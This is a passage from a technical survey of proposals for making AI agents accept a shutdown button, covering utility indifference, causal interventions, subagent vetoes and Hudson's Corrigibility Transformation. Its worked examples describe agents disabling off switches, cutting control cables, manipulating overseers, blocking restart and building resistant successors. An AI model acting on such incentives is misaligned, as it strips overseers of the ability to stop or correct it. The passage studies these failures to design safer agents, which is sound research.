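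The first objection came from somebody who tried to apply this to a robot that fetches coffee. Its off switch works only once, when the robot is halfway there, and a cat may be lying in the way just beyond that point. People want to let the robot run and switch it off if it is about to step on the cat. Fetching the coffee is worth 1, tampering with the switch loses 0.1, and going round the cat loses 0.2. If the cat is there, a robot that cares only about coffee gets 0.9 by tampering, 0.8 by going round, and 0 by carrying on and letting people switch it off. The objector couldn't see which two utility functions to balance, because a robot that is off can't fetch coffee, so a press is the worst case for it and there is no intermediate point where it is indifferent to the switch.

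The proposal's author replied that the second utility has to reward being off, for example by giving a higher score when fewer transistors in the house change state. The author calculated that, with this change, the robot would choose at random between two plans. In both it walks straight at the cat, but in one it leaves the off switch working, expecting people to turn it off, and in the other it disables the switch.

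The author later abandoned the approach because of a different case. The button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed, and a coin flip determines whether a bet pays out in paperclips or staples. The agent could build a mechanism that makes the coin follow the button, or one that makes the button follow the coin. Only the second mechanism takes control of the button, but the actions, probabilities and utilities can be identical in the two cases, so a rule that depends only on those will treat them alike. The do-operator distinguishes them, because setting the button from outside affects how the coin lands if the coin follows the button, but leaves the coin at even odds if the button follows the coin.

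## Checking how an agent with intervened beliefs behaves

An agent that uses the do-operator plans as if nothing in the world determined whether its button is pressed, although people actually press it for reasons. To see how much harm this false belief does, we can make it true on rare occasions by letting a random event set the button instead of people. We then ask what an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would do if only those occasions counted towards its utility.

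### The blocked signal

Armstrong was the first to rely on a random event. In his 2010 report, the designers wire up explosives so that a quantum measurement almost certainly sets them off if it returns a 1 instead of a 0. The correction described earlier compares only worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, which makes the AI indifferent to the result. A reader commenting on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the post in which Armstrong presented the idea, worked out that such an AI would act as if it were certain of getting a 0.

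Fallenstein analysed a version for the shutdown button. The signal from the button travels along a wire, and there is a tiny chance that something interrupts it. The agent switches to U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. The correction term compares the presses that get through with those that don't, as in Armstrong's *indifference utility functions*. The U_S terms cancel as before, and the score of a first action becomes

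P(no press) · E[U_N | no press] + P(press) · E[U_N | press, signal blocked]

The agent gives a press its true probability, but acts as if every press will fail.

This stops the lottery trick, which the original correction scored at 999,999. The winning cases now keep their true weight of one in ten million, and the losing cases count at −1 each, so the plan scores −0.9. But this only works if the agent can't interfere with the wire. If it can, it will make sure that the button goes down and that the signal fails only when the ticket wins, and the score returns to 999,999. Fallenstein could see no way to rebuild the trick with a truly independent wire, but hadn't proved it impossible.

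The agent has a different weakness in how it bets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal fails once in a million presses, and that the agent has 100 units of money and a businessperson has 1,000. The agent promises to get its own button pressed and bets all its money against all of the businessperson's that the signal won't get through. The businessperson accepts. The agent considers only presses where the signal fails, so it values the bet at 1,100 and declining at 100. The signal then gets through, and the agent loses all its money, but the bonus in the correction term still credits it with 1,100, as if it had won. The bet also gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed, although the correction was supposed to remove such reasons.

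### What the agent does well

Taylor's three-sided die works without the correction term because the agent earns utility only if the die lands on one of two rare faces, one that holds the button up and one that pushes it down. The agent then gains nothing by causing or preventing a press, so it leaves the button alone if tampering with it has any downside.

Once the agent sees whether the button is up or down, it pursues the right goal. If the button is down, the agent can rule out the face that holds the button up, so it can only gain utility from U_S. If the button is up, the same reasoning leaves only U_N.

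Until then, the agent prefers to keep its options open. Suppose it has a stock of steel. Turning the steel into paperclip machinery immediately scores 100 under U_N and 0 under U_S. Waiting until it has seen whether the button is pressed scores 90 under U_N, because of the delay, and 40 under U_S, because the agent can use the steel to make the site safe. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) At equal weights, building now scores 50 and waiting scores 65, so the agent waits. It will also collect more steel, which is useful to it in either case.

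As with the earlier safeguard, equal weights make this a mistake if people rarely press the button. Olah and Taylor's rule avoids this mistake, since waiting is better only when q is above 0.2. The rule doesn't avoid the failures below, because they come from the intervention itself.

### Bets that the agent always loses

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that people want to press the button, and it is pressed exactly when they want to press it. An agent that treats the button as set from outside still assigns probability 0.2 to people wanting to press it, but thinks that their wishes don't affect whether it is pressed.

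| People | Button | True probability | Agent's weight at q = 0.5 | Agent's weight at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to press | Down | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Want to press | Up | 0 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Don't want to press | Down | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Don't want to press | Up | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At equal weights, the agent assigns a total probability of 0.5 to the two middle rows, where the finger and the button disagree, although they never actually do. A bookmaker can offer to pay the agent 1.5 units if they disagree, in return for 1 unit if they agree. If both U_N and U_S increase with money, the agent scores the bet at 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and accepts. It loses 1 unit every time, and the bookmaker can repeat the offer as long as there are further presses to bet on.

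Setting q to the true probability makes the agent harder to exploit, but not impossible. At q = 0.2, the agent gives disagreement a weight of 0.32, so it refuses this bet, which scores −0.2, but accepts one that pays 3, which scores 0.28. The bookmaker can promise any sum because the agent will never collect it.

An agent can make such bets even when it understands the world well. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* assumes that an AI's beliefs are in perfect order and gives it a separate module for choosing actions from a causal graph. A later note at the top calls the work obsolete because the design "will not make correct side bets on whether the button will be pressed."

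This flaw matters even if there are few bookmakers, because the agent will overvalue any plan that pays off when people want one thing and the button does another, and some of those plans target people.

### Preventing resistance to a dead button

Taylor credits Yudkowsky with noticing the most troubling of these plans. Suppose the overseers try to press the button with probability 0.3. If the button doesn't respond, they will stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, reducing the value of its project under U_N from 100 to 0.

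In reality, the button works and nobody needs a bomb. But one half of the agent's calculation supposes that something holds the button up whatever people do. Its expected U_N in that branch is

E[U_N | do(no press)] = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

Suppose the agent can spend 5 units on manipulating the overseers so that they won't resort to force, which makes the branch worth 95. If this makes no difference under U_S, the manipulation adds 12.5 to the score at equal weights, and the agent would manipulate them as long as doing so took fewer than 30 units. An agent that believed the truth about the button would see no gain in manipulating them, because it would expect the overseers to succeed on their first try.

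The fixed-point rule has the same problem. With honest work as the candidate, q is 0.3, and the U_N part of the score is 0.7 × 70 = 49 for honesty and 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 for manipulation, so honest work isn't stable. If the easiest way to keep the overseers calm is to convince them that nothing is wrong, they will also stop pressing the button, and q will fall to 0. Manipulation then scores 95 against 70 for honesty, so it is stable. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press, but its manipulation prevents one anyway because the overseers no longer want to press the button.

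The other half of the calculation has a similar fault. It assumes that the button is pressed whatever people want, and with probability 0.7 they didn't want it pressed. In that case, they would presumably find the agent switched off and turn it back on. If staying off is worth 10 under U_S and being restarted is worth 0, this branch is worth 3. An agent that can make itself impossible to restart by giving up 1 unit raises the branch's value to 9.

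Designers could tell people not to use force if the button fails, or not to restart a machine that has turned itself off. Taylor considers the first instruction brittle and unrealistic, and it does seem strange to expect people to follow it when their off switch has just failed. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* raises the same objection to rare-event versions of the correction term. These versions make an AI indifferent between a world where people change its goal and one where they try and fail. After failing, people will try again, look for other ways to shut the AI down, or panic. The post argues that the comparison should instead be with a world where people chose to leave the goal alone, which would move the intervention from the button to the overseers' wishes.

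### Code that runs after the press

Because the do-operator cuts only the arrows into the button, the agent treats the two halves of its shutdown system very differently.

Suppose a routine in the agent's code parks its machinery safely after the shutdown button is pressed. Keeping the routine lowers U_N by 2 units, and deleting it lowers U_S after a press from 50 to 0.

| Choice | U_N with the button held up | U_S with the button held down | Score at q = 0.5 |
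|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the routine | 98 | 50 | 74 |
| Delete the routine | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The agent gives up the 2 units, and would do so at any q above 1/26. By Theorem 6, the agent with a correction term would delete the routine to keep them.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that the model used in the 2015 paper partly explains the correction-term agent's neglect. That model puts the utility function outside the world the agent reasons about, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the agent's reward function inside the world and simulates an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. Even with a correction term, this agent avoids rewriting its post-press rewards in any way that would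 change what it builds. However, Holtman's correction term differs from the one in the 2015 paper, so this result doesn't show that the original formula works.

### The cable between people and the button

The agent behaves much worse toward everything upstream of the button. Suppose the button is in the agent's casing, and people press it from across the room using a copper cable. The agent's project is worth 100 under U_N, shutting down after a press is worth 50 under U_S, and people use the cable with probability 0.3. Cutting up the cable for its copper adds 0.01 under U_N.

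With the button set from outside, it doesn't matter whether the cable is there. Keeping it scores 100(1 − q) + 50q, and cutting it scores 100.01(1 − q) + 50q. Cutting is better by 0.01(1 − q), so at any q below 1 the agent disables its own off switch for a scrap of copper. It would do the same for any smaller positive gain.

In the earlier examples, the agent left the button accessible because walling it in or destroying it lowered U_N. The do-operator removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but gives it no reason to refrain. A very small gain or loss can therefore decide whether it interferes. Holtman's simulations show this with an agent that is also indifferent to a press. At one point the agent can press its button or disable it, and either action can change the number of cars it builds in that step. If it would build 1 per cent fewer cars, it leaves the button alone.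 If output would stay the same, it is indifferent between its options, and if it would build 1 per cent more, it tampers with the button.

Holtman's answer is to build the agent and button so that tampering uses up substantial resources, which he thinks is usually not very difficult. That helps against an agent that might strip out the cable, but not against one that lets it corrode. If a repair would lower utility by 0.01, the agent won't make it, and physical barriers add no penalty for neglect. Inspections would help more. If people check the cable and halt the project when they find it damaged, the agent takes the resulting loss into account because that loss doesn't depend on the state of the button.

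Under the fixed-point rule, cutting the cable is the only stable action of the two, and it also undoes the good result about shutdown code. Once the cable is cut, nobody can press the button, so q is 0. The agent keeps its parking routine only if q is above 1/26, so it will delete the routine too. With constant weights, it maintains the routine even though nobody can trigger it.

### How little weight the actual world gets

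Arbital's article on utility indifference ends its account of Olah and Taylor's rule with the suspicion that the agent may misbehave because it attaches "probability 0 or very low probability to the actual world", having lost the true correlation between the button and other things.

In *Causal, Casual and Curious*, Pearl relates the do-operator to imaging, a procedure that moves the probability of each excluded world only to the remaining worlds most like it. Conditioning instead shares the probability of the excluded worlds among all the remaining ones, in proportion to the probability each already had.

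Suppose people want to press the button with probability 0.2. If we condition on the button being up, we rule out the worlds where they want to press it, and all the probability goes to worlds where they don't. If we instead set the button to "up" by intervention, the 0.2 moves to the most similar worlds, where people want to press the button but it stays up, which never happens. Setting the button to "down" moves 0.8 to worlds where it goes down although nobody wanted to press it, which never happens either. If we weight the two interventions equally, half of the total probability ends up on impossible worlds, and this is the same half that the bookmaker was able to exploit.

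With one button and one moment for pressing it, the agent still assigns half its probability to worlds that can occur. That share would be far smaller if people could use the button repeatedly. Suppose the button pauses the agent for a day, and the agent treats each day's button as set from outside, with equal odds of being pressed or not. The agent then assigns a probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million, to the button matching people's wishes for 20 days in a row, although in reality this is certain.

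The result is even more extreme with the three-sided die. If each of the two rare faces has a one in a million chance, the agent disregards the other 999,998 cases in every million.

A low weight does no harm by itself, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But the worlds the agent does care about differ systematically from the actual one, so what it learns about the actual world can mislead it or be useless.

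### Seeing somebody reach for the button

The waste is easiest to see when the agent gets a warning. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land, then makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then the button goes down if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 6 under U_S, a staple is worth 4 under U_N, and anything else is worth 0. The setup comes from early discussion of Taylor's proposal, with numbers added.

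The agent can't affect the coin, so q is 0.5 whatever it does. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which actually earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. But when we set the button from outside, the coin no longer predicts it. The sensible policy then makes each item half the time in both branches, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.5. Always making a paperclip scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, so it is the only stable policy, and it actually earns 3. The sensible policy is stable only if the two items are worth the same.

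A programmer's hand moving towards the button is a warning of the same kind. We would like an agent that sees it to start winding down dangerous work, since people probably have a good reason for pressing the button. An agent with intervened beliefs sees the hand but doesn't count it as evidence about the button, so it carries on with the weights it had before. The do-operator discards the correlation between the hand and the button to stop the outcome pump, but the agent needs that correlation here.

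Pressing the button can also cause trouble if the designers write the intervention into the agent's beliefs, because the agent may then be certain that the button will stay up. When somebody presses it, the agent has to update on an event to which it gave probability zero, which under Bayes's rule means dividing zero by zero. A comment on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* makes this point about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its designers might want it to ignore the effects of its answers, and could send each answer through a quantum process with a minute chance of erasing it. If they did this by altering the oracle's probabilities, it would afterwards know that something impossible had happened, which the commenter thought was "probably not a healthy thing for an AI."

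Altering the utilities instead allows the agent's beliefs to stay accurate. The agent with the die knows that the blank side almost certainly came up and that a person pressed the button. It still pursues U_S, because there is a small chance that the die pushed the button down at the same moment. The agent must never observe the die, because if it opened the hidden mechanism and saw that the mechanism hadn't moved, every action would score zero, and the agent would have no more reason to shut down than to carry on.

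### Swapping the goal instead of the button

Holtman avoids impossible button states in another way. His simulated agent can often predict with certainty that people will press the button in the next step. The 2015 correction term includes the expected U_N given that they don't press it, which is undefined when the agent is certain they will. When Holtman set such terms to zero in the simulator, the agent lobbied people to delay the press, and he argues that no other constant would have worked.

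He next tried leaving out the conditions. The agent then behaved well unless its lobbying was very effective, in which case it lobbied for an earlier press. The correction still went back one step and replayed the agent's last action before the press. If that action had built 9 petrol cars, each counted as 2 under the old rewards and −2 under the new ones, so the agent got a bonus of 36. The agent discounts future rewards, so the bonus was worth more to it if the press came earlier.

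Holtman's final version starts from the world as it is when the button is pressed and changes only the reward function inside the agent. It calculates how much reward the agent would get from there if it kept its old reward function, subtracts what it would get with the new one, and adds the difference as a bonus. The button is down in this calculation, so nothing has probability zero, and the agent can predict the press correctly. In the simulations, the agent did no lobbying at any strength tested.

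Holtman's correction also handled the gambling arm fairly well. In this test, the agent can stake a step's output of 10 cars on a gamble that yields 20 or nothing, with an arm that presses the button if the agent loses. The agent with the 2015 correction gambled even when its chance of winning was 0.3. With Holtman's correction, the agent ignored the arm when deciding whether to gamble, and gambled only when its chance of winning was at least 0.5. It still builds the arm when the odds are good, unless building it uses resources.

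The calculation still subtracts the agent's earnings after a press, and the agent can exploit this. Holtman considers a device that detects an agent running purely on the new rewards and sabotages it. No such agent exists outside the calculation, so the device does no actual damage, but it lowers the amount subtracted, which raises the bonus. When given the option, the simulated agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman fixes this by moving the new rewards outside the imagined world, so that no device there can detect them.

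His approach answers the worry about dividing by zero, but probably not the one about resistance. In the first half of the calculation, the agent keeps its old goal in a world where people have just pressed the button. The simulated people don't react to this, but real people would see a machine ignoring its off switch. If they fought back, the old goal would be worth less to the agent, so it would again have a reason to prevent their resistance in advance.

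## Choosing which event to intervene on and how to combine the branches

An agent that treats its button as set from outside will maintain the link from the button to itself, but not the link from people to the button. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* gives examples of both. Such an agent will accept a small penalty to find out whether somebody has pressed the button, or to fix the circuit breaker, but it might press the button by accident if the button lies in its path.

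Designers can move this boundary by intervening on a different event. People want the agent off, so they press the button, and a signal travels to the agent. The blocked wire that Fallenstein analysed is at the end of this chain, and Olah and Taylor's button is in the middle. If the designers instead intervene on people's wish to turn the agent off, the button and its cable are both downstream of the intervention, so the agent has a reason to keep them working.

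### Setting the wish to press

The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2021), in *Stop button*, proposes a utility function of this kind. In the notation used so far, it is

E[U_S | do(somebody wants to press)] + E[U_N | do(nobody wants to press)]

Here U_S is high if the agent shuts down soon after the button goes down, say within a minute, and low otherwise. The two terms have equal weight, so the agent behaves as though there were always a 50 per cent chance that it should stop.

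In the earlier example, an agent could cut the cable to its shutdown button to gain 0.01 units of copper. Its project was worth 100 and shutting down was worth 50.

| Choice | U_N if nobody wants to press | U_S if somebody wants to press | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cable | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Cut the cable | 100.01 | 0 | 100.01 |

Cutting the cable now loses almost 50 units, because people who want to stop the agent can't. The agent does well only if the button goes down exactly when people want it to, so the sum rewards a working link between people's wish to stop the agent and its shutdown.

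The same reasoning applies to the usual ways of cheating. If the agent presses the button itself regardless of what people want, it loses the 100 units of U_N and gains nothing, since people who want to press can do so without its help. It has no reason to make people want to press, or to stop them wanting to, because each term fixes in advance whether they want to. The post also describes a case where people are so pleased with the agent that they decide to destroy the button. Destroying it would lower the U_S term, so the agent does better if it talks them out of it.

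Intervening on whether people want to shut the agent down also removes its incentive to prevent them from resisting when the button doesn't work. In the branch where nobody wants to stop the agent, nobody tries to bomb it, so honesty is worth 100 and manipulation 95. In the other branch, people want the agent off, so they won't switch it back on. This works only if the intervention changes what people want. If it only keeps them from reaching for the button, they may still be hostile and look for another way to stop the agent.

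The designers could replace the equal weights with the true probability that people want to press, as in Olah and Taylor's rule. Keeping the cable is then better whenever that probability is above 1/5,001. Cutting the cable doesn't make people any happier with the agent, so if the probability is 0.3 before the cut, it is still 0.3 afterwards. Keeping the cable is therefore the only stable choice of the two.

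The post lists several flaws in its proposal. The agent can never be sure that a person who wants to press the button will manage to, since he might trip on the way. It therefore has reason to build an elaborate system for watching people and to press the button for them at the first clear sign that they want it pressed. It also has reason to keep people alive, possibly in conditions worse than death, because the dead can't press the button. The designers have to decide whose wish counts, since "nobody wants to press," read literally, requires every human being to approve of the agent.

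The worst flaw is that the agent's helpers can keep working after it shuts down. In one of the post's scenarios, the agent shuts down as asked while its drones go on to turn everybody into paperclips, and both terms are still high. The agent may prefer to delegate its work, since an accident could press its button but wouldn't stop the drones. In the comments, tailcalled pointed out a simpler version, in which the agent shuts down but arranges to start up again. Both problems come from U_S, which measures only whether the agent stops. If U_S also counts the damage done by runaway machines, the agent has a reason to make them halt, whichever event the designers intervene on.

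### Wishes that have ordinary causes

Nate Soares, first author on the 2015 paper, raised a harder objection in the comments, with an example that follows such an agent over two days.

Suppose an agent's project goes badly, and shutting down starts to look like the better option. The agent considers frightening people into pressing the button, but only wishes set by intervention count towards U_S, so this would gain it nothing. Now suppose the agent is building something lethal, and people are horrified and want to shut it down. What they have just seen caused this wish, so if the agent heeds only wishes set by intervention, it can lock the doors to the button and carry on. Soares couldn't see what beliefs would make the agent ignore its influence over people in the first case and still obey them in the second.

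The reply was that an agent has no special way to tell the two kinds of wish apart. The designers would train it in simulations that use one model for physics and another for people, joined only through people's bodies. They could then swap in people who want to press the button, or people who never will. In some runs, the agent does something alarming before the designers switch on the wish to press. An agent that locks its doors in such a run scores badly, so training discourages locking them even when people have good reason to object. If people already want to press the button, setting their wish to "press" changes nothing.

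Soares answered that a capable agent could test which branch it is in by doing something frightening and watching how people react. If they stay calm, something must be holding their wishes in place, so the agent knows it is in the branch where nobody will stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frightening people loses 1 unit in each branch, while staying ready for both outcomes loses 10 units of U_N. The agent that frightens people scores 99 + 49 = 148, and the cautious one scores 90 + 50 = 140.

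To block the test, tailcalled specified that people in the stopping branch may be content at first and turn against the agent later, so early contentment doesn't show which branch the agent is in. Soares then pointed out that an agent waiting for a later change would resist anyone who wanted to stop it in the first few days, since their wishes might not yet be the ones that count. The definition was changed again so that the stopping branch covers every history in which somebody tries to press the button at any time, and the other branch covers only histories in which nobody ever does.

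Soares eventually restated the idea without mentioning training. The agent is certain that people's desire to shut it down will follow a course chosen at random in advance, which it can't change. It gets U_S if that desire ever passes a threshold, and U_N otherwise. Soares couldn't find a flaw in this version in 30 seconds, which he counted as progress. Such an agent watches people closely and sees no benefit in deceiving them about its purposes. He added that his institute had studied a closely related version, in which the agent switches goals when somebody presses the button but doesn't treat the press as evidence that it should stop. In tailcalled's version, the agent does treat the press as evidence, which gives it a reason to keep the button but makes its picture of the world less accurate.

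The agent's false beliefs about shutdown still have consequences. Right after writing his restatement, Soares noticed that someone could take the agent's money by betting that people will want to shut it down once it starts acting scary. In reply, tailcalled gave an example that is worse because it gives the agent a reason to be dangerous. Somebody offers the agent $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable if nobody shuts it down. The agent thinks the unsafe act won't affect whether people shut it down, so it expects to earn the money easily.

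The participants in the thread never agreed on whether training could produce the required belief. Soares expects an intelligent system to notice that everything in its simulations obeys physics except people's opinion of it, and to conclude that it has left training once people start reacting normally. The reply was that neural networks learn exceptions easily if the data always contain them. I don't think the thread settles this, but the objection weakens the wider use of the idea more than its use for the button.

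### From a button to preferences in general

The intervention extends naturally from a single wish to everything people want. In the comments, tailcalled suggests picking a probability distribution A over utility functions that people might have, and giving the agent the objective

U = E_{v∼A}[v | do(H = v)]

Here H stands for people's preferences. The designers draw a utility function v, set H to v in the model, let the agent act, and score the result by v. They repeat this for many draws and average the scores.

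The follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, uses the example of an agent that orders food for a meetup. Suppose people are equally likely to want pizza, chilli or a vegetable stir-fry, and the agent earns 1 point if they get what they want. If it always orders pizza, it averages 1/3 of a point. Talking everybody into wanting pizza doesn't help, because the designers have already set what people want. If it listens and then orders, it averages 1 point. So the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about a preference it can't change.

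At a real meetup, though, people repeatedly object to a dish just after the agent suggests it. The agent will work out that its suggestions prompt the objections. But it cared about people's remarks only as evidence of a preference fixed beforehand, so remarks it caused no longer give it any evidence, and it has no reason to heed them. This is the same problem as in Soares's Tuesday example, and here the post concedes it.

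More training doesn't fix this. In the simulations, an objection follows a suggestion only by coincidence. Say that happens one time in ten. Five objections in a row would then occur once in 100,000 runs, so a policy that stops listening after five loses almost nothing in training. In real life, the agent may get five in a row in one evening. The post concludes that, in general, the situation the agent will actually face shouldn't look like an astronomical coincidence in training.

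According to the post, a stop button largely avoids the problem because the agent is supposed to shut down at the first sign that somebody wants it to, before it has seen many reactions. That defence seems reasonable for an agent that people watch closely from the start, but it is weaker for one that works among people for months before anybody wants to stop it. The post contains no fix that would scale to continuous control. Before this, tailcalled already doubted that an agent could infer people's values from their behaviour, and preferred to intervene on simple, concrete acts such as reaching for a button.

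### Two subagents and a veto

All the rules so far add the two branches together, which requires weights. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, go back to setting the button but replace the sum with a negotiation. Their system contains two subagents, each an expected-utility maximiser with its own goal and its own intervention:

- The normal subagent maximises E[U_N | do(unpressed), observations].
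- The shutdown subagent maximises E[U_S | do(pressed), observations].

The system acts twice, and people may press the button in between. At each step both subagents must agree on what to do. If either refuses, the system takes a default action that the designers chose in advance. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts, and that neither regards the default as the best possible outcome.

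The subagents quickly agree that in the second step, the shutdown subagent will take control if somebody presses the button, and the normal subagent will take control otherwise. Each is certain that the button will end up in the state that gives it control, so each thinks it has given up nothing. The system therefore follows the right goal once it has seen whether the button was pressed.

The first step is where the veto matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system runs a building site with an unstable slope.

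| First action | Normal subagent's score | Shutdown subagent's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (the default) | 20 | 40 | Happens if they disagree |
| Build machinery that ignores the button | 100 | 0 | Shutdown subagent vetoes it |
| Build machinery that halts on command | 99 | 45 | Both can accept it |
| Shore up the slope and build less | 60 | 70 | Both can accept it |

The two subagents agree only on actions that are at least as good as the default for both. The shutdown subagent prefers the default to building machinery that ignores the button, so this system, unlike the agent with a correction term, won't build it.

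The table contains no button probability because each subagent scores its actions as if the state of the button were certain. There is therefore nothing to weight and no fixed point to find. But the table leaves two acceptable actions, and the choice between them depends on each subagent's bargaining power. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of it to the normal subagent, which would favour the machinery that halts. In the comments, Wentworth adds that the pair should behave like an expected-utility maximiser of some sort, whose probability of a press mostly reflects bargaining power rather than evidence.

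So the weights return in another form. An agent that added the branches would choose the halting machinery over the slope if its weight on U_S were below 39/64, or about 0.61. The veto adds a floor, so the subagents would never build the machinery that ignores the button. The adding agent would build it if its weight on U_S were only 0.01, because it would score that machinery at 99 and the machinery that halts at 98.46.

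Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default action the most important difficulty. Doing nothing is the obvious choice because it should be fairly harmless, but it works only if the shutdown subagent scores some other action higher. If the subagent scored the default at 80 instead of 40, it would veto everything else in the table, and the machine would never do anything. One commenter thought that finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

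They also list problems the proposal doesn't try to solve. The subagents need to agree with each other, and with people, about what counts as a button press. One of them might break out and act on its own instead of negotiating. The system also does nothing to preserve the button or the people who use it, so neither subagent has much reason to avoid a plan that kills the operators as a side effect.

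### What the subagents would agree to

One objection in the comments applies the outcome pump to this new setting. Three situations are equally likely. In A somebody presses the button, in B nobody does, and in C the system wins a paperclip lottery and gains control of the button. Both utilities are 0 in A and B. In C, U_N is 6 and U_S is −6. If the system presses the button in C, the expected U_N given no press is 0, and the expected U_S given a press is −3. If it leaves the button alone in C, these expected values rise to 3 and 0. Both subagents gain, so they should agree to control the button.

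Wentworth replied that this calculation conditions on the button. With the do-operator, C keeps its probability of 1/3 whatever the system plans to do there, so the normal subagent expects 2 and the shutdown subagent −2 in either case. The objector accepted this but worried that both subagents would have a strong incentive to observe the button clearly, because their outcomes depend entirely on it and they expect it to move by itself. People might cut its wires or block the camera, so both subagents would most prefer the button in a vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people near it.

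That fits with Wentworth's reply to another commenter, who feared that the system would copy itself and leave out the part that carries the signal. Wentworth replied that both subagents want an accurate reading of the button because each expects the reading to favour it. This answer is convincing about the signal, but it does not address access to the button, which lies on the other side of the intervention. The copper cable would be as unsafe with these subagents as with a single agent.

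The problem of bad bets also returns. Taylor pointed out that the system will bet heavily that the button is independent of whether people press it. Wentworth first suggested adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs, which would care only about making money from the other two and would bring the system's odds closer to the true odds. He had no argument either way about whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button.

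The incentive to prevent resistance returns for the same reason. The normal subagent still gains by manipulating people in advance, and the shutdown subagent still gains by making the machine impossible to restart. Neither plan has to make the other subagent worse off, so they could agree to both.

Another commenter asked whether the veto would rule out investment. Suppose the default yields 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 now and 10 at each later step. The shutdown subagent is sure that the later steps will never come, so it counts only the loss of 1 and vetoes the investment. Wentworth replied that those numbers are the normal subagent's utilities, and U_S needn't count the lost unit at all. This is right, but it makes the proposal depend more on specifying U_S correctly, because U_S has to ignore ordinary losses and still penalize anything that would make shutdown harder.

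The bargaining could fail if each subagent threatens to veto everything unless it gets an equal share, which would defeat the plan to give the normal subagent most of the power. Another comment describes a bargain in which the system builds a successor that checks the button only in the first round, then permanently pursues the goal of whichever subagent matches the button's state. Both subagents would accept, and later presses would do nothing. The reply was that the basic model allows only one chance to press. For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add a subagent for each time the first press might come. The subagents that assume a later press should veto such a successor.

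This seems unlikely to work for controls much more complex than a button. Ten yes-or-no instructions allow 1,024 combinations, each with its own subagent. If each subagent independently had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing any given plan, about one plan in 30,000 would avoid a veto. The commenter who raised this problem still thought the proposal plausibly solved the shutdown problem itself.

Some readers thought Holtman had already done so. Wentworth disagreed. He argued that before a button press, Holtman's agent acts as though it will pursue its old goal indefinitely, so it has no reason to build successors that stop. A defender pointed to Holtman's simulations, in which the agent doesn't build resistant successors, and offered to code any counterexample. Wentworth suggested having the agent choose once between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars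 after a press. He was confident that the simpler version of Holtman's agent would choose the first machine, but less sure about the full version.

### Predicting what would happen if the agent refused

A more recent design, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), bases its prediction on an action the agent could actually take. It lets the agent reject any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. A plain-language account, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, compares this to replacing the "Shutdown" button with one marked "Please Shut Down".

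Each action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. For each action, the agent predicts how much long-term reward it would earn under its original goal if it took that action and rejected all updates. Its immediate reward is this prediction, whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts updates. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by staying switched on to collect more later. It can still make long-term plans, because the prediction covers the long term.

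Hudson illustrates this with an agent that can unplug its off switch. Suppose the task is worth 100, unplugging the switch subtracts 5, δ is 1, and a person is certain to ask the agent to stop.

| Action | Reward under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 100 | 100 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 95 | 95 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 95 | 96 |
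| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 101 |

Accepting updates with the switch plugged in is the worst option under the original goal but the best after the transformation. The agent never gains by unplugging the switch, because the prediction is already calculated as if the agent could refuse updates without penalty, and the bonus then gives it enough reason to accept them.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake. The transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, and until the first update request the agent performs as well as it would with the original goal. The performance result assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. With a modified version, any agents that the agent builds also have no incentive to avoid updates. The method has no branches to weight and doesn't require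 the agent to believe that its button moves by itself.

*Corrigibility Transformation* tests the idea in two gridworlds, which are simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. One covers shutdown and the other covers a major change of goal. The paper's 2026 conference version adds tests on language models writing code, with the transformed goal supplied in the prompt. The systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update arrived. These results show that a system can follow such a goal in simple settings, but they are weaker evidence about a capable agent that looks hard for loopholes.

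The cable is one such loophole. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage actions that block updates without reducing the agent's utility, so designers should make sure that disrupting the update channel does reduce it. If cutting the cable gains 0.01 units of copper, the agent predicts 100.01 units for cutting it and 100 for leaving it, because it assumes in both cases that it will refuse any update. It therefore cuts the cable and sets itself to accept updates, which can no longer arrive.

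The problem of prevented resistance may also remain, because the prediction concerns a real refusal, which real people might respond to with force. With the earlier numbers for the overseers and their bombs, the transformed rewards are 71 for honest work and 96 for manipulation, so the agent manipulates people. Setting the wish to press avoids both failures, but only if the agent keeps believing, against all the evidence, that nothing it does can change what people want.

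## Judging a design by formal definitions and impossibility proofs

Researchers have found most failures so far by thinking of a case that broke a particular design. With a formal definition of good shutdown behaviour, designers can test a proposal against whole classes of cases. An impossibility proof can keep them from looking for an agent that can't exist.

### Defining human control

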